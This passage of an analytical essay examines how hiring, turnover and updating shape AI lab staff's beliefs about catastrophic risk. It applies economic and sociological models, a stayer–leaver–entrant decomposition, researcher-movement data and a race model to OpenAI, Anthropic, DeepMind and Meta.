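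So conversations over lunch could preserve a lab's outlook even when all the staff follow the news. A manager can also influence what staff conclude. In the model, a manager who only wants agreement should let everyone share interpretations, which favours the view that there is little to learn. One who wants an accident to change behaviour should keep people from hearing that it was unsurprising. This suggests that open discussion may not always improve a lab's judgement.

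This model is incomplete, because people sometimes accept an explanation that fits their expectations badly. It also ignores evidence that is hard to reinterpret, such as an AI system that now does a lab employee's job.

### Van den Steen's model of hiring and learning

Van den Steen's 2010 model of shared beliefs combines hiring with learning. It rests on four main assumptions:

- People have different priors about the right course of action.
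- Employees make decisions that affect how well the company does.
- Managers can screen applicants, and applicants can choose between companies.
- People who work together learn from the same experience.

The hiring part needs only a little algebra in a stripped-down form. A lab must choose between releasing a model early and testing it for longer, and only one choice is right. The manager thinks early release is right with probability *m*. A right decision is worth *V*, and a wrong one is worth nothing. If an employee who agrees with the manager makes the decision, the manager expects *mV*. If an employee who disagrees makes it, she expects (1 − *m*)*V*. The like-minded employee is therefore worth more to her by

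*mV* − (1 − *m*)*V* = (2*m* − 1)*V*.

If the decision is worth 100 and she is 90% sure, she would give up as much as 80 to have the like-minded employee. If she is only 60% sure, she would give up 20. She wants people who will do the right thing, and those who share her beliefs seem most likely to her to do it, so she would prefer them even if she didn't enjoy agreement or dislike argument. Van den Steen points out that a shared culture can be a side effect of decisions that managers make for other reasons.

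Employees have a similar reason to look for a like-minded manager. In the 2001 model, an employee develops a project and the manager decides whether to carry it out. The employee gains only if the manager approves it and it succeeds, so its expected value to her depends on her confidence in it times the manager's. Say a researcher is 70% sure that a safety project is the right approach and gives a product 30%, while her manager gives them 20% and 80%. The safety project scores 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the product scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so she will work on the product, though she thinks it is probably a mistake. If her manager were 80% sure of the safety project, it would score 0.56, so she has a strong reason to move to a manager like that.

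Jan Leike's complaint that his team at OpenAI was struggling for computing power fits this part of the model well. OpenAI had hired people to work on controlling superintelligence and then approved less of that work than they wanted. LeCun's exit from Meta also fits, though he held a very different belief.

The learning part works best on questions that come up repeatedly. Suppose two colleagues disagree about how often their lab's tests catch a dangerous model. One says 50% of the time and the other says 90%, and each holds that opinion as firmly as if it came from ten earlier cases. They then work together on forty more dangerous models, and the tests catch thirty. The first should now say (5 + 30)/50, or 70%, and the second (9 + 30)/50, or 78%, which reduces their disagreement from 40 percentage points to 8.

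The manager also affects what employees can learn, because she decides what the company tries. For example, if a lab never delays a release, nobody there finds out what a delay would have achieved.

### What Van den Steen's model predicts

Shared beliefs should be strongest among the most important employees, since *V* is larger for a head of research than for an accountant. They should also be stronger where employees make important decisions and the manager has firm beliefs. Both conditions seem to hold at labs whose founders have strong opinions about AI and give researchers a lot of freedom.

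Older companies should have more uniform beliefs because they have had longer to screen people and to learn together. Successful companies should too, plausibly because people take success as evidence that the manager was right. Van den Steen notes that a link between a strong culture and good performance may therefore exist because success produces the culture, rather than the other way round. Anthropic's commercial success could make its staff surer of the founders' outlook without being evidence that the founders are right about catastrophe.

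In the model, a culture can survive turnover because managers look for replacements who share it. The model also predicts that managers will be particularly choosy about early hires, since the effects of those choices last. Anthropic's first staff came mostly from the AI safety community, which is consistent with this prediction.

From an outsider's point of view, companies tend to spend too much on like-minded employees. A manager who is 90% sure of being right would pay up to 80 for the like-minded employee, while an outsider who thinks the manager is only 60% likely to be right would value that employee at 20. At an ordinary company the outsider might be a shareholder, but at an AI lab it could be anyone who would die in a catastrophe. By favoring agreement too much, the lab would also lose colleagues who might have seen a catastrophe coming.

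In the 2001 model, the best companies in a market tend to have leaders with very strong beliefs, but so do the worst, because such leaders commit fully to one course. Studying only the successful companies therefore makes strong beliefs look wiser than they are.

### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll first published a computer simulation of how culture passes between employees in 1991. *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (Harrison and Carroll, 2021) develops it into a general account that combines hiring, socialization and turnover. They find that the movement of people is central to shaping a culture, and some of their results would surprise anyone who considers only socialization. Their model includes how fast the company grows, how carefully it selects recruits, how it socializes them, how many people leave and how alienated employees feel (Stanford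 Graduate School of Business, 2006).

A much simpler calculation with similar assumptions shows how growth and turnover can have unexpected effects. Suppose a lab's founders put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, while people outside put it at 5%. Each year, socialization moves every employee's estimate 30% of the way towards the founders'. It also wears off, which moves the estimate 10% of the way back towards the outside view. The two effects balance at 20%, so the estimate of anyone who stays long enough settles near that level.

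If *m* is the lab's average and *h* is the average among recruits, who make up a fraction *f* of the staff after each year's hiring, then

next year's *m* = (1 − *f*) × (0.6*m* + 8) + *f* × *h*.

A steady lab replaces 10% of its staff each year and doesn't grow, so *f* is 10%. A fast-growing one doubles every year while 20% of its staff leave, so *f* is 60%. These are the averages at which they settle:

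| | Recruits say 5% | Recruits say 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Steady lab | 17% | 21% |
| Fast-growing lab | 8% | 22% |

If the labs hire people with ordinary views, fast growth nearly eliminates the founders' influence. But if they hire people who already share the founders' worry, the fast-growing lab stays slightly closer to the founders' views than the steady one, because most of its employees are too new to have drifted from the views they arrived with. High turnover without growth has the same effect, because it also raises *f*.

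Turnover can also strengthen a lab's outlook if the people who leave are those alienated by it. Suppose half of a lab's hundred employees put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other half put it at 5%, for an average of 12.5%. If twenty of the less worried half leave and their replacements average 12.5%, the lab's average rises to 14%. If forty leave and are replaced in the same way, it rises to 15.5%. In this example, higher turnover brings the lab closer to its founders' view.

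The same calculation can help show how a lab keeps its outlook. If new recruits put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, employees with four years' service put it at 18%, so long-serving staff are much more worried than newcomers. If recruits put it at 23%, four-year employees put it at about 20%, slightly lower than newcomers do. Samuel Marks's report that concern rises with seniority looks more like the first case, provided that senior people have also been there longest.

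*Organizational Demography and Culture* uses a simulation to examine whether organizations with more varied lengths of service also have more varied cultural views. They usually did, but the strength of the link depended on the context, and simple alternative explanations were also plausible. Variation in length of service is therefore at best a rough guide to how varied a lab's beliefs are.

### What the models imply for the labs

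A model with hiring and departures easily explains the change of outlook among Meta's research leaders, which is hard to explain by Bayesian updating alone. But such a model can't explain why a group whose members haven't changed would become more worried within weeks of an accident.

For Anthropic, the models make different predictions. Van den Steen's model predicts growing agreement as the company gets older and more successful. By Harrison and Carroll's reasoning, the company's tenfold growth should have diluted the founders' outlook unless it kept selecting for people who shared that outlook. Dilution is the better guess for OpenAI, where leogao thinks most employees hold no strong beliefs about AI's future.

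Surveys could help distinguish the explanations if researchers compared labs' beliefs in log odds. If everyone reads the news the same way and nobody moves, each lab's log odds should change by the same amount. A change in the gap between labs would mean that people had moved between them, influenced each other or interpreted the news differently. A formula can then split the change into a part due to turnover and a part due to changed minds.

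Van den Steen's model includes both hiring and learning, so the question is how much each contributes. Learning should have more influence than hiring on opinions about what AI can do, because each new AI model tests those opinions. Labs can't repeatedly test their beliefs about catastrophe, so hiring should matter more there.

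## Measuring turnover and changed minds separately

A lab that surveyed its staff at two dates could work out exactly how much of any change in their average belief came from turnover. It would need separate averages for stayers, leavers and entrants. The change in the lab's mean is then the sum of three parts:

1. the change in the stayers' mean
2. the leavers' share of the old staff × (the stayers' old mean − the leavers' mean)
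3. the entrants' share of the new staff × (the entrants' mean − the stayers' new mean)

To derive this, let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the stayers' old and new means, *L* the leavers' mean and *E* the entrants' mean. Let *p* be the leavers' share of the old staff and *q* the entrants' share of the new staff. Then

old mean = (1 − *p*)*S*₁ + *pL* = *S*₁ − *p*(*S*₁ − *L*)

new mean = (1 − *q*)*S*₂ + *qE* = *S*₂ + *q*(*E* − *S*₂)

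new mean − old mean = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *p*(*S*₁ − *L*) + *q*(*E* − *S*₂).

This is an identity, true by arithmetic whatever people's reasons for joining, leaving or changing their minds.

Economists use the same formula to study productivity. A country's manufacturers can become more productive on average because existing companies improve, weak ones close or strong ones open. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* (Melitz and Polanec, 2015) applied the formula to Slovenia from 1995 to 2000, when value added per worker rose by about 50 points on the paper's logarithmic scale. Surviving companies contributed 44.9 points, and the closure of weaker ones added 7.7. New companies subtracted 2.3 because they were less productive than the survivors.

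The formula compares entrants with stayers at the same date. An older method compares every group with the overall average at the start, and it attributes 9.9 points of growth to the new Slovenian companies. It can also overstate the effect of hiring at a lab. Suppose an accident raises everyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 8% to 16%, inside and outside the lab, and 70% of the lab's staff joined in the meantime. The older method attributes 5.6 of the 8 points to hiring, though the recruits think the same as everyone else. The formula attributes all 8 points to changed minds.

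### A lab that triples in size

A lab's mean estimate of the risk of catastrophe can fall without anyone changing their mind. For example, a lab might have 1,000 staff, of whom 100 put the risk at 30% and 900 put it at 8%. If the 100 leave and the lab hires 2,100 people who put it at 4%, the mean falls from 10.2% to 5.2%.

The leavers were 10% of the old staff, so they account for 0.1 × (8 − 30) = −2.2 points. The entrants are 70% of the new staff, so they account for 0.7 × (4 − 8) = −2.8 points.

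Now suppose an alarming event raises the stayers' estimates from 8% to 12%, and the entrants say 8% instead of 4%. The mean still falls, to 9.2%, even though every stayer has become more worried.

| Part of the change, in percentage points | Nobody changes their mind | Stayers become more worried |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 0 | +4.0 |
| Leavers | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Entrants | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Total | −5.0 | −1.0 |

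Persuading the hundred leavers to stay would have raised the final mean by 0.8 points, from 5.2% to 6.0%, rather than by 2.2. The formula gives the larger figure because it measures the leavers' effect on the old, smaller staff, but after the lab grew they would have been only 100 of 3,100 people. If the leavers had still gone but the lab had hired 2,100 people as worried as the stayers, the mean would have ended at 8%.

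In a fast-growing lab, hiring can change the average level of worry more than famous resignations do. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in October 2024 and 10,473 on LinkedIn in July 2026, by the count that thezvi reproduces. Even if nobody left, about 84% of the July 2026 staff had joined after October 2024. If those recruits were on average one point less worried than their longer-serving colleagues, they would have lowered OpenAI's mean by 0.84 points. For departures to lower the mean as much, about 70 of the original 1,700 would have had to leave, each 20 points more worried than the people who stayed. LinkedIn's counts are rough, and nobody knows whether the recruits were less worried.

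### What the formula leaves out

Socialization counts as changed minds. If recruits arrive at 4% and drift up to 8% because their colleagues are worried, they are stayers by the next survey, and their drift looks the same as updating on evidence. Socialization that happens before a recruit's first survey can be miscounted as hiring. If she arrives at 4% but says 10% in that survey, she counts as someone the lab hired at 10%.

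People may also leave because they have changed their minds, and the formula can then miss both the change and the departure. Suppose all 1,000 staff say 8% in January. In the spring, 100 of them become alarmed and move to 30%, and in the summer they resign. In December the remaining 900 still say 8%. The formula shows no change from any source, because it uses the leavers' answers from January. With another survey in May, the average would have risen 2.2 points from changed minds, then fallen 2.2 points by December from departures. Annual surveys might have missed Jacob Coxon altogether, since he spent only four months at Anthropic.

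A mean also hides disagreement. If half the stayers go from 8% to 2% and the other half from 8% to 14%, their mean doesn't change, although people at the lab would probably argue much more.

It also hides changes in power, unless the researchers weight people by their influence. Melitz and Polanec weight companies by size, and they split the survivors' part into the change in the plain mean and the change in how closely size and productivity go together. The same split works for a lab. Suppose ten equally influential people stay, and nine put the chance of catastrophe at 5% while one puts it at 40%, for a mean of 8.5%. If the most worried one becomes chief scientist and gets 40% of the influence, and the others share the rest equally, the weighted mean rises to 19% even though nobody has joined, left or changed their mind. Some of what happened at OpenAI when Jakub Pachocki replaced Ilya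 Sutskever would count as this kind of shift in influence.

The choice of scale can also matter. In log odds, the second version of the invented lab shows a fall of only 0.02, with the stayers adding 0.45, the leavers subtracting 0.16 and the entrants subtracting 0.31. Percentage points give a few very worried people more weight than log odds do. They are the natural choice for describing how much danger the staff expect on average, while log odds are better for studying how people respond to evidence.

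### How opinion changes in whole countries

Sociologists ask the same question about countries, where young people gradually replace older ones who grew up in different conditions, a process called cohort replacement. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) separated the effect of cohort replacement on American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988 from the effect of individuals changing their minds. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. Cohort replacement did so steadily, while the effect of individuals changing their minds varied erratically from one survey to the next.

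Later research suggests that adults change their minds less than they seem to. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions that a survey put repeatedly to the same Americans between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models:

- In the active updating model, a person's answer is her last answer plus her reaction to whatever has happened since, so changes tend to last.
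- In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline. Events move her away from it for a while and then she returns.

The second model fitted better overall. Most of the apparent change was short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues, which is a reason to expect more of it at AI labs.

Telling the two models apart takes at least three surveys. An engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% before a break-in and 15% just after it may have changed her mind, or she may only have been frightened. If she still says about 15% a year later, she has probably changed her mind.

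*Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Opinions on sensitive subjects changed more through younger generations replacing older ones than opinions on other subjects did, perhaps because people who avoid a subject learn little about what others think. If labs work the same way, beliefs about catastrophe should change mainly through turnover where the subject is awkward, and more through people changing their minds at a lab like Anthropic, where they talk about it all the time.

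Their method follows groups born in the same years, without tracking individuals. A lab could do the same with groups hired in the same year. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, by tkeskinturk, describes software that could help by dividing a change in average opinion into the parts due to changes in the groups' sizes, changes of opinion within groups, and the interaction between the two. But resignations are a much bigger problem for this method than deaths, because they are more likely to depend on the opinions being measured. The staff hired in 2023 could look calmer in 2026 simply because the most worried of them had quit.

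### A test based on timing

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey point out that beliefs should shift quickly after a shock if people are changing their minds, while turnover shifts them gradually. The speed of a shift is therefore a rough test of which process caused it, even when nobody has surveyed the staff.

Turnover is slow even at a lab that doubles in size every year. In two months such a lab grows by about 12%, so entrants make up about 11% of its staff. If they are 10 points more worried than the stayers, they raise the mean by only 1.1 points.

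In the summer of 2026, several labs seemed to become more worried quickly. Their employees published "Pacing the Frontier" a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and by mid-September the leaders of four labs supported slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders made their statements within nine hours on Saturday, 12 September. Dario Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. All four had been at their labs since the beginning, so turnover can't explain what they said.

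Updating can't explain the nine hours very well either, because hardly anyone revises a considered opinion about human extinction that quickly. Musk had called for a pause in 2023, and Altman had spoken of a frightening, uncontrollable phase of AI before Coxon resigned, as VandeHei and Allen note. More likely the four already held these views, and each statement made the next one safer to make. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may also have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

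Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do. But Nolan had reported three days earlier that the sale was already slipping towards 2027, so OpenAI may have given up little by announcing the delay, which makes the announcement weak evidence of belief.

The evidence that people changed their minds is stronger for the preceding two months. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that labs must slow down. In comments thezvi collects from signers of the July statement, Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needs more resources "than we thought". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes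 a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race can safely go, so people there had evidently not all reached the same conclusion.

These people had changed their minds about what labs should do, but not necessarily about how likely catastrophe was. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, so he could have kept his estimate of 10% to 25% throughout and decided only that extra time had become useful. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Without an earlier figure from him, it's unclear whether he had become more worried or just more outspoken.

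Amodei's new position lasted at least until November, when he followed his September essay with more detailed proposals. He would have been less likely to do that if the break-in had only frightened him briefly.

### Three labs compared

The answer differs between labs, and between a lab's leaders and the rest of its staff.

| Group | Apparent change | What the evidence favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
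| OpenAI's leaders, 2023–2024 | Lost prominent people who were worried | Leavers | Moderately |
| OpenAI's leaders, 2026 | Warned more openly | Stayers, through updating or greater willingness to speak | Strongly for stayers, weakly for either cause |
| OpenAI's staff as a whole | Unknown | Entrants, because of rapid growth | Weakly |
| Anthropic's founders | Came to support a slowdown | Stayers, probably through updating | Strongly for stayers, moderately for updating |
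| Anthropic's staff as a whole | Unknown | Entrants, because of rapid growth | Weakly |
| Meta's research leaders | Went from dismissing loss of control to warning about it | Leavers and entrants | Fairly strongly |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Became slightly more concerned | Updating, possibly under his new colleagues' influence | Weakly |

Meta's research leaders are the clearest case of turnover, because Yann LeCun and Alexandr Wang had both stated their views before they moved. The clearest case without turnover is Anthropic's founders. All seven are still at the company, so any change in their views as a group must come from founders changing their minds.

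For staff as a whole, the table shows only that there are enough entrants to dominate the average. Whether they raised or lowered it depends on what they believed when they joined, which no lab has published.

### The records that would settle it

Researchers could fill these gaps with repeated anonymous surveys linked to the dates when people joined and left. An outside organization would give each employee a random code. The lab would supply the dates, job type and seniority for each code, but would never see anyone's answers. Every three months, employees would estimate the risk of catastrophe by a fixed date, such as the end of 2040.

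New employees would also take the survey in their first week, and departing employees would take it in their last week and give their main reason for leaving. The first-week survey would separate the effect of hiring from that of early socialization, and the last-week survey would identify people who changed their minds shortly before resigning.

If the interval between surveys is short, such as three months, most staff would be stayers. This matters because the parts of the formula can become very large when few stayers remain. Suppose nine in ten of a lab's staff have joined since the first survey, departures did not affect the average, and the remaining tenth have raised their estimate from 10% to 20%. If the entrants' estimate is 10%, the stayers' part is +10 points and the entrants' part is −9, for a total of +1. The sum is correct, but the parts suggest two large, opposite changes at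 a lab whose average rose by only one point.

A second question should ask whether people would state their estimate publicly under their own names. If a break-in raised estimates at several labs and the estimates stayed high for the next two or three surveys, people would have changed their minds. If it raised only their willingness to speak, they would have been just as worried before. Answers to both questions from June and September 2026 would have resolved most of the uncertainty about that summer.

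*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, also calls for a survey of lab employees, but that survey would ask whether they would publicly sign some version of a conditional pledge. Their answers would measure readiness to act, which depends on much more than a person's estimate of the risk.

The sample need not be very large. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, 400 stayers would give a standard error of 15/√400 = 0.75 points, enough to detect a two-point shift fairly reliably. There would be far fewer leavers, but this would add little uncertainty. With 50 leavers from a staff of 1,000 and the same spread of answers, the standard error of their mean is about 2.1 points. The formula multiplies this by their 5% share, which leaves only about 0.1 points of uncertainty in their part.

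Missing answers are a more serious problem. Only about a quarter of Anthropic's staff answered its August poll. If worried employees stop answering because they have lost trust in the lab, they will look like leavers in the survey data. Researchers could check for this by comparing the earlier answers of people who dropped out with those of people who continued.

One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* guessed that publicity and attribution select for lower estimates, and that knowing who ran the survey influenced some answers. Anonymity would help, but a random code gives little protection to the only person who left a small safety team that quarter. The organization would therefore have to combine such answers over a year or more before publishing them.

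## How researchers' choice of lab affects the race

When a worried researcher leaves a lab, the effect on the race depends partly on where she goes and who replaces her. She might join a more cautious lab, start a new one or leave the industry.

### Who moves where

The best-known figures come from the investment firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

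Fast growth can produce lopsided ratios like these even if nobody cares which lab they work for. Suppose people leave every lab at the same rate, take new jobs in proportion to the vacancies, and labs hire only to grow. The flow from lab A to lab B is then proportional to

A's staff × B's staff × B's growth rate,

and the flow back is the same except that it has A's growth rate. The staff numbers cancel, which leaves B's growth rate divided by A's. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports estimates by the firm Zeki Data that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Growth alone would therefore give a ratio of 5.6 to 1 from DeepMind, about half the reported figure, but only 1.6 to 1 from OpenAI. The two firms' data cover different periods, so this is rough. Still, more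 of the OpenAI ratio needs another explanation, and OpenAI is where many safety researchers had lost trust in the leadership.

The best evidence for 2026 is Zeki's data on 20,900 people in technical roles at ten companies. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Fear of catastrophe is unlikely to have driven these moves, since Meta was the second most common destination.

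Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), which an AI search tool compiled from press reports, lists 41 direct moves between labs from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly during its hiring drive in June and July 2025. In 2026, 11 of the 14 moves were to OpenAI or Anthropic. However, Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) covers almost the same period and finds only 14 moves in total, so these lists are far from complete.

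The most prominent moves of 2026 came in June, when two well-known researchers left Google within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, went to Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

### Pay, shares and computing power

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures were due to large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, low morale, and frustration with Google's place in the race. Zeki's founder also cited DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing research. None of these reasons concerns catastrophe. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found a startup. The Week's *Google* (2026) cites the available venture funding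 and the chance to run his own company, and notes that Alphabet invested in the startup.

Pay was large enough to affect researchers' choice of lab. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that some OpenAI researchers earned more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop people joining Ilya Sutskever's new startup.

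Chinese companies have had similar turnover without any known dispute about extinction. 凤凰网 counts more than 100 senior moves over the past year among China's large technology companies and leading AI startups. ByteDance's main model team alone lost nearly 70 technical staff. 凤凰网 attributes the moves to some companies giving up on building their own base models, and to people wanting to start or join new companies.

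A lab's total computing power is a weaker explanation for why researchers move, because Google has plenty and still lost people. Researchers care about their own team's share, as Jan Leike showed when he complained that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power. His move to Anthropic is one of the few with a documented safety motive.

Pay may often decide whether people leave a lab, and beliefs influence where they go. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who hadn't received one, and that he said employees were staying anyway. Perhaps they stayed for the mission, but Anthropic's valuation more than doubled over the following winter, so they may also have expected to earn more by staying.

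### Two labs and a hundred researchers

Suppose two labs employ fifty researchers each. Half of the hundred researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and the other half put it at 2%. If both groups are split evenly between the labs, each lab's average estimate is 16%. If all the more worried researchers work at one lab, its average is 30% and the other lab's is 2%. Each lab has a dangerous model ready and holds it back if its average estimate exceeds some threshold.

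| Threshold | Mixed labs | Sorted labs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both hold back | One releases |
| 20% | Both release | One releases |

Sorting is better at the 20% threshold and mixing is better at the 10% threshold, but mixing's advantage is larger. Suppose each release really has a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe. At the 10% threshold, mixing removes this danger completely. At the 20% threshold, sorting prevents one of two releases, which lowers the total risk from 29% to 16% if the dangers are independent. If both models share the same flaw, preventing the second release doesn't reduce the risk. Shared flaws are fairly likely because labs train their models in similar ways.

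Sorting matters even when it is incomplete. Starting from an even mixture, the less worried lab goes below 10% once eleven of its worried researchers have swapped places with unworried ones. The other lab goes above 20% after eight swaps.

### Leaders, talent and staff pressure

Real labs don't decide by averaging their researchers' opinions. Suppose each leader has half the say, one leader puts the risk at 30% and the other at 2%, and the threshold is 10%. With mixed staff, the weighted averages are 23% and 9%, so one lab releases. If the worried researchers all join the worried leader, the averages are 30% and 2%, and one lab still releases. But if they all join the unworried leader, both labs average 16% and hold back. In this case, worried researchers do the most good at the lab they would least like to join. (At a 20% threshold the same choice would be a mistake, because both labs would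 then release.)

A new leader can also change a lab more than many job moves do. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. If the two men see the risk of catastrophe differently, the handover could affect DeepMind's decisions more than that summer's resignations did.

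The model also leaves out how caution affects whom a lab can keep. Shazeer, for example, left Google in 2021 after it refused to release his chatbot, a decision that 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) attributes to worries about safety. Google brought him back in 2024, but he stayed for less than two years. A lab that holds back an AI model may lose its most impatient researchers, leaving a staff that is more cautious but possibly less able to compete.

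Other researchers want more caution. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that one OpenAI investor thinks AI companies must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best people.

It is unclear how much staff opinion constrains management. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. But OpenAI says its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology, and other sources pointed to the political backlash against AI. OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Both examples of influence concern politics, and staff can change a lobbying position much more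 easily than they can stop a profitable release.

### Workers who care about the mission

Sorting may also make labs faster. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model workers who care about an organization's mission as well as their pay. An employer values a project's success at π and offers a bonus *b* for it. The worker also values success in itself, at θ. She chooses how hard to work, and her effort equals the probability of success. If an effort of *e* costs her *e*²/2, she will choose *e* = *b* + θ. The employer then expects to gain

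(π − *b*)(*b* + θ),

which is greatest when *b* = (π − θ)/2, provided that she has no better offer and θ is less than π.

Say π is 0.6. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time, while one who shares the mission (θ = 0.3) gets 0.15 and succeeds 45% of the time. When other employers bid for her, the bonus has to rise, but an employer whose mission she shares can still pay 0.3 less than one whose mission she doesn't care about. This difference would help explain how Anthropic could refuse to match Meta's offers and keep most of its people.

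In the model, the only stable arrangement matches workers with employers who share their mission. Otherwise, some worker and employer could both do better by leaving their current partners for each other. If AI labs work the same way, this sorting makes all of them more productive, including the least cautious. Mark Zuckerberg's aim of giving everyone superintelligence is also a mission, and people who believe in it will work harder at Meta than people who think it reckless.

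In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer who disagrees with a worker about the mission may do best to compromise. If a manager wants one month of safety testing, a researcher wants five, and both care equally about deviations from their ideal, the best compromise is three months. Labs whose managers and researchers disagree would therefore tend towards moderate policies, and labs where they agree would tend towards extreme ones. Besley and Ghatak also warn that an organization whose staff share its mission becomes conservative, because changing the mission would demotivate them. At Anthropic, this could protect the company's caution but also make it harder to stop building AI.

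### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

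If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or full safety if that exceeds 1. Extra safety costs a team some of its chance of winning, and losing hurts more when enmity is high. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. If everyone knows every team's capability, the best team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

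These are the chances of disaster when µ is 0.8:

| | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 49% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 73% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 47% | 61% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 73% | 80% |

The figures aren't forecasts, but they suggest several ways researchers' moves could affect the race. Researchers who leave to found a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021, add a team. Those who move between existing labs bring knowledge of what their old lab can do, which makes the race more dangerous in this model. But they may also reduce enmity, because it is harder to think the worst of a lab where friends work. Sorting could increase enmity if each lab's staff hear only their own side. Jacob Coxon, for example, thought some of his colleagues at Anthropic were too paranoid about OpenAI.

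The race also becomes safer when the best researchers gather at the leading lab, and more dangerous when they spread to its closest rival, because a leader that is further ahead chooses a higher level of safety. If capabilities are public and enmity is 0.5, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 20%, while one who is 0.3 ahead chooses 60%.

The model's largest omission is disagreement about the danger, since every team in it knows exactly how risky its choices are. A lab that wrongly believed the risk was 2% might neglect safety even if it had a comfortable lead or no rivals at all.

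### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organization that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to improve it, which he called voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* describes one of his examples, the Nigerian railways. The customers most likely to complain about bad service were businesses with cargo to ship, and they had quickly switched to trucks. The managers cared little about the lost revenue because the government subsidised the railways, and those customers were no longer there to press for improvements.

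Worried researchers at OpenAI may have been in a similar position to those businesses, with Anthropic as the truck. In the two-lab model, suppose a lab holds back its AI model only if its researchers' average estimate of the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. If fifteen of its fifty researchers are worried, the average is 10.4% and the lab holds back. If one of the fifteen resigns and nobody replaces her, the average drops to exactly 10% and the lab releases.

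Researchers who can easily leave a lab can also have more influence inside it, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. The staff letter that helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 worked because almost everyone there threatened to leave at once. But this influence depends on how much managers would mind the loss, and they would badly miss a researcher who makes the lab's models better, but perhaps not one whose job is to say that a model isn't ready.

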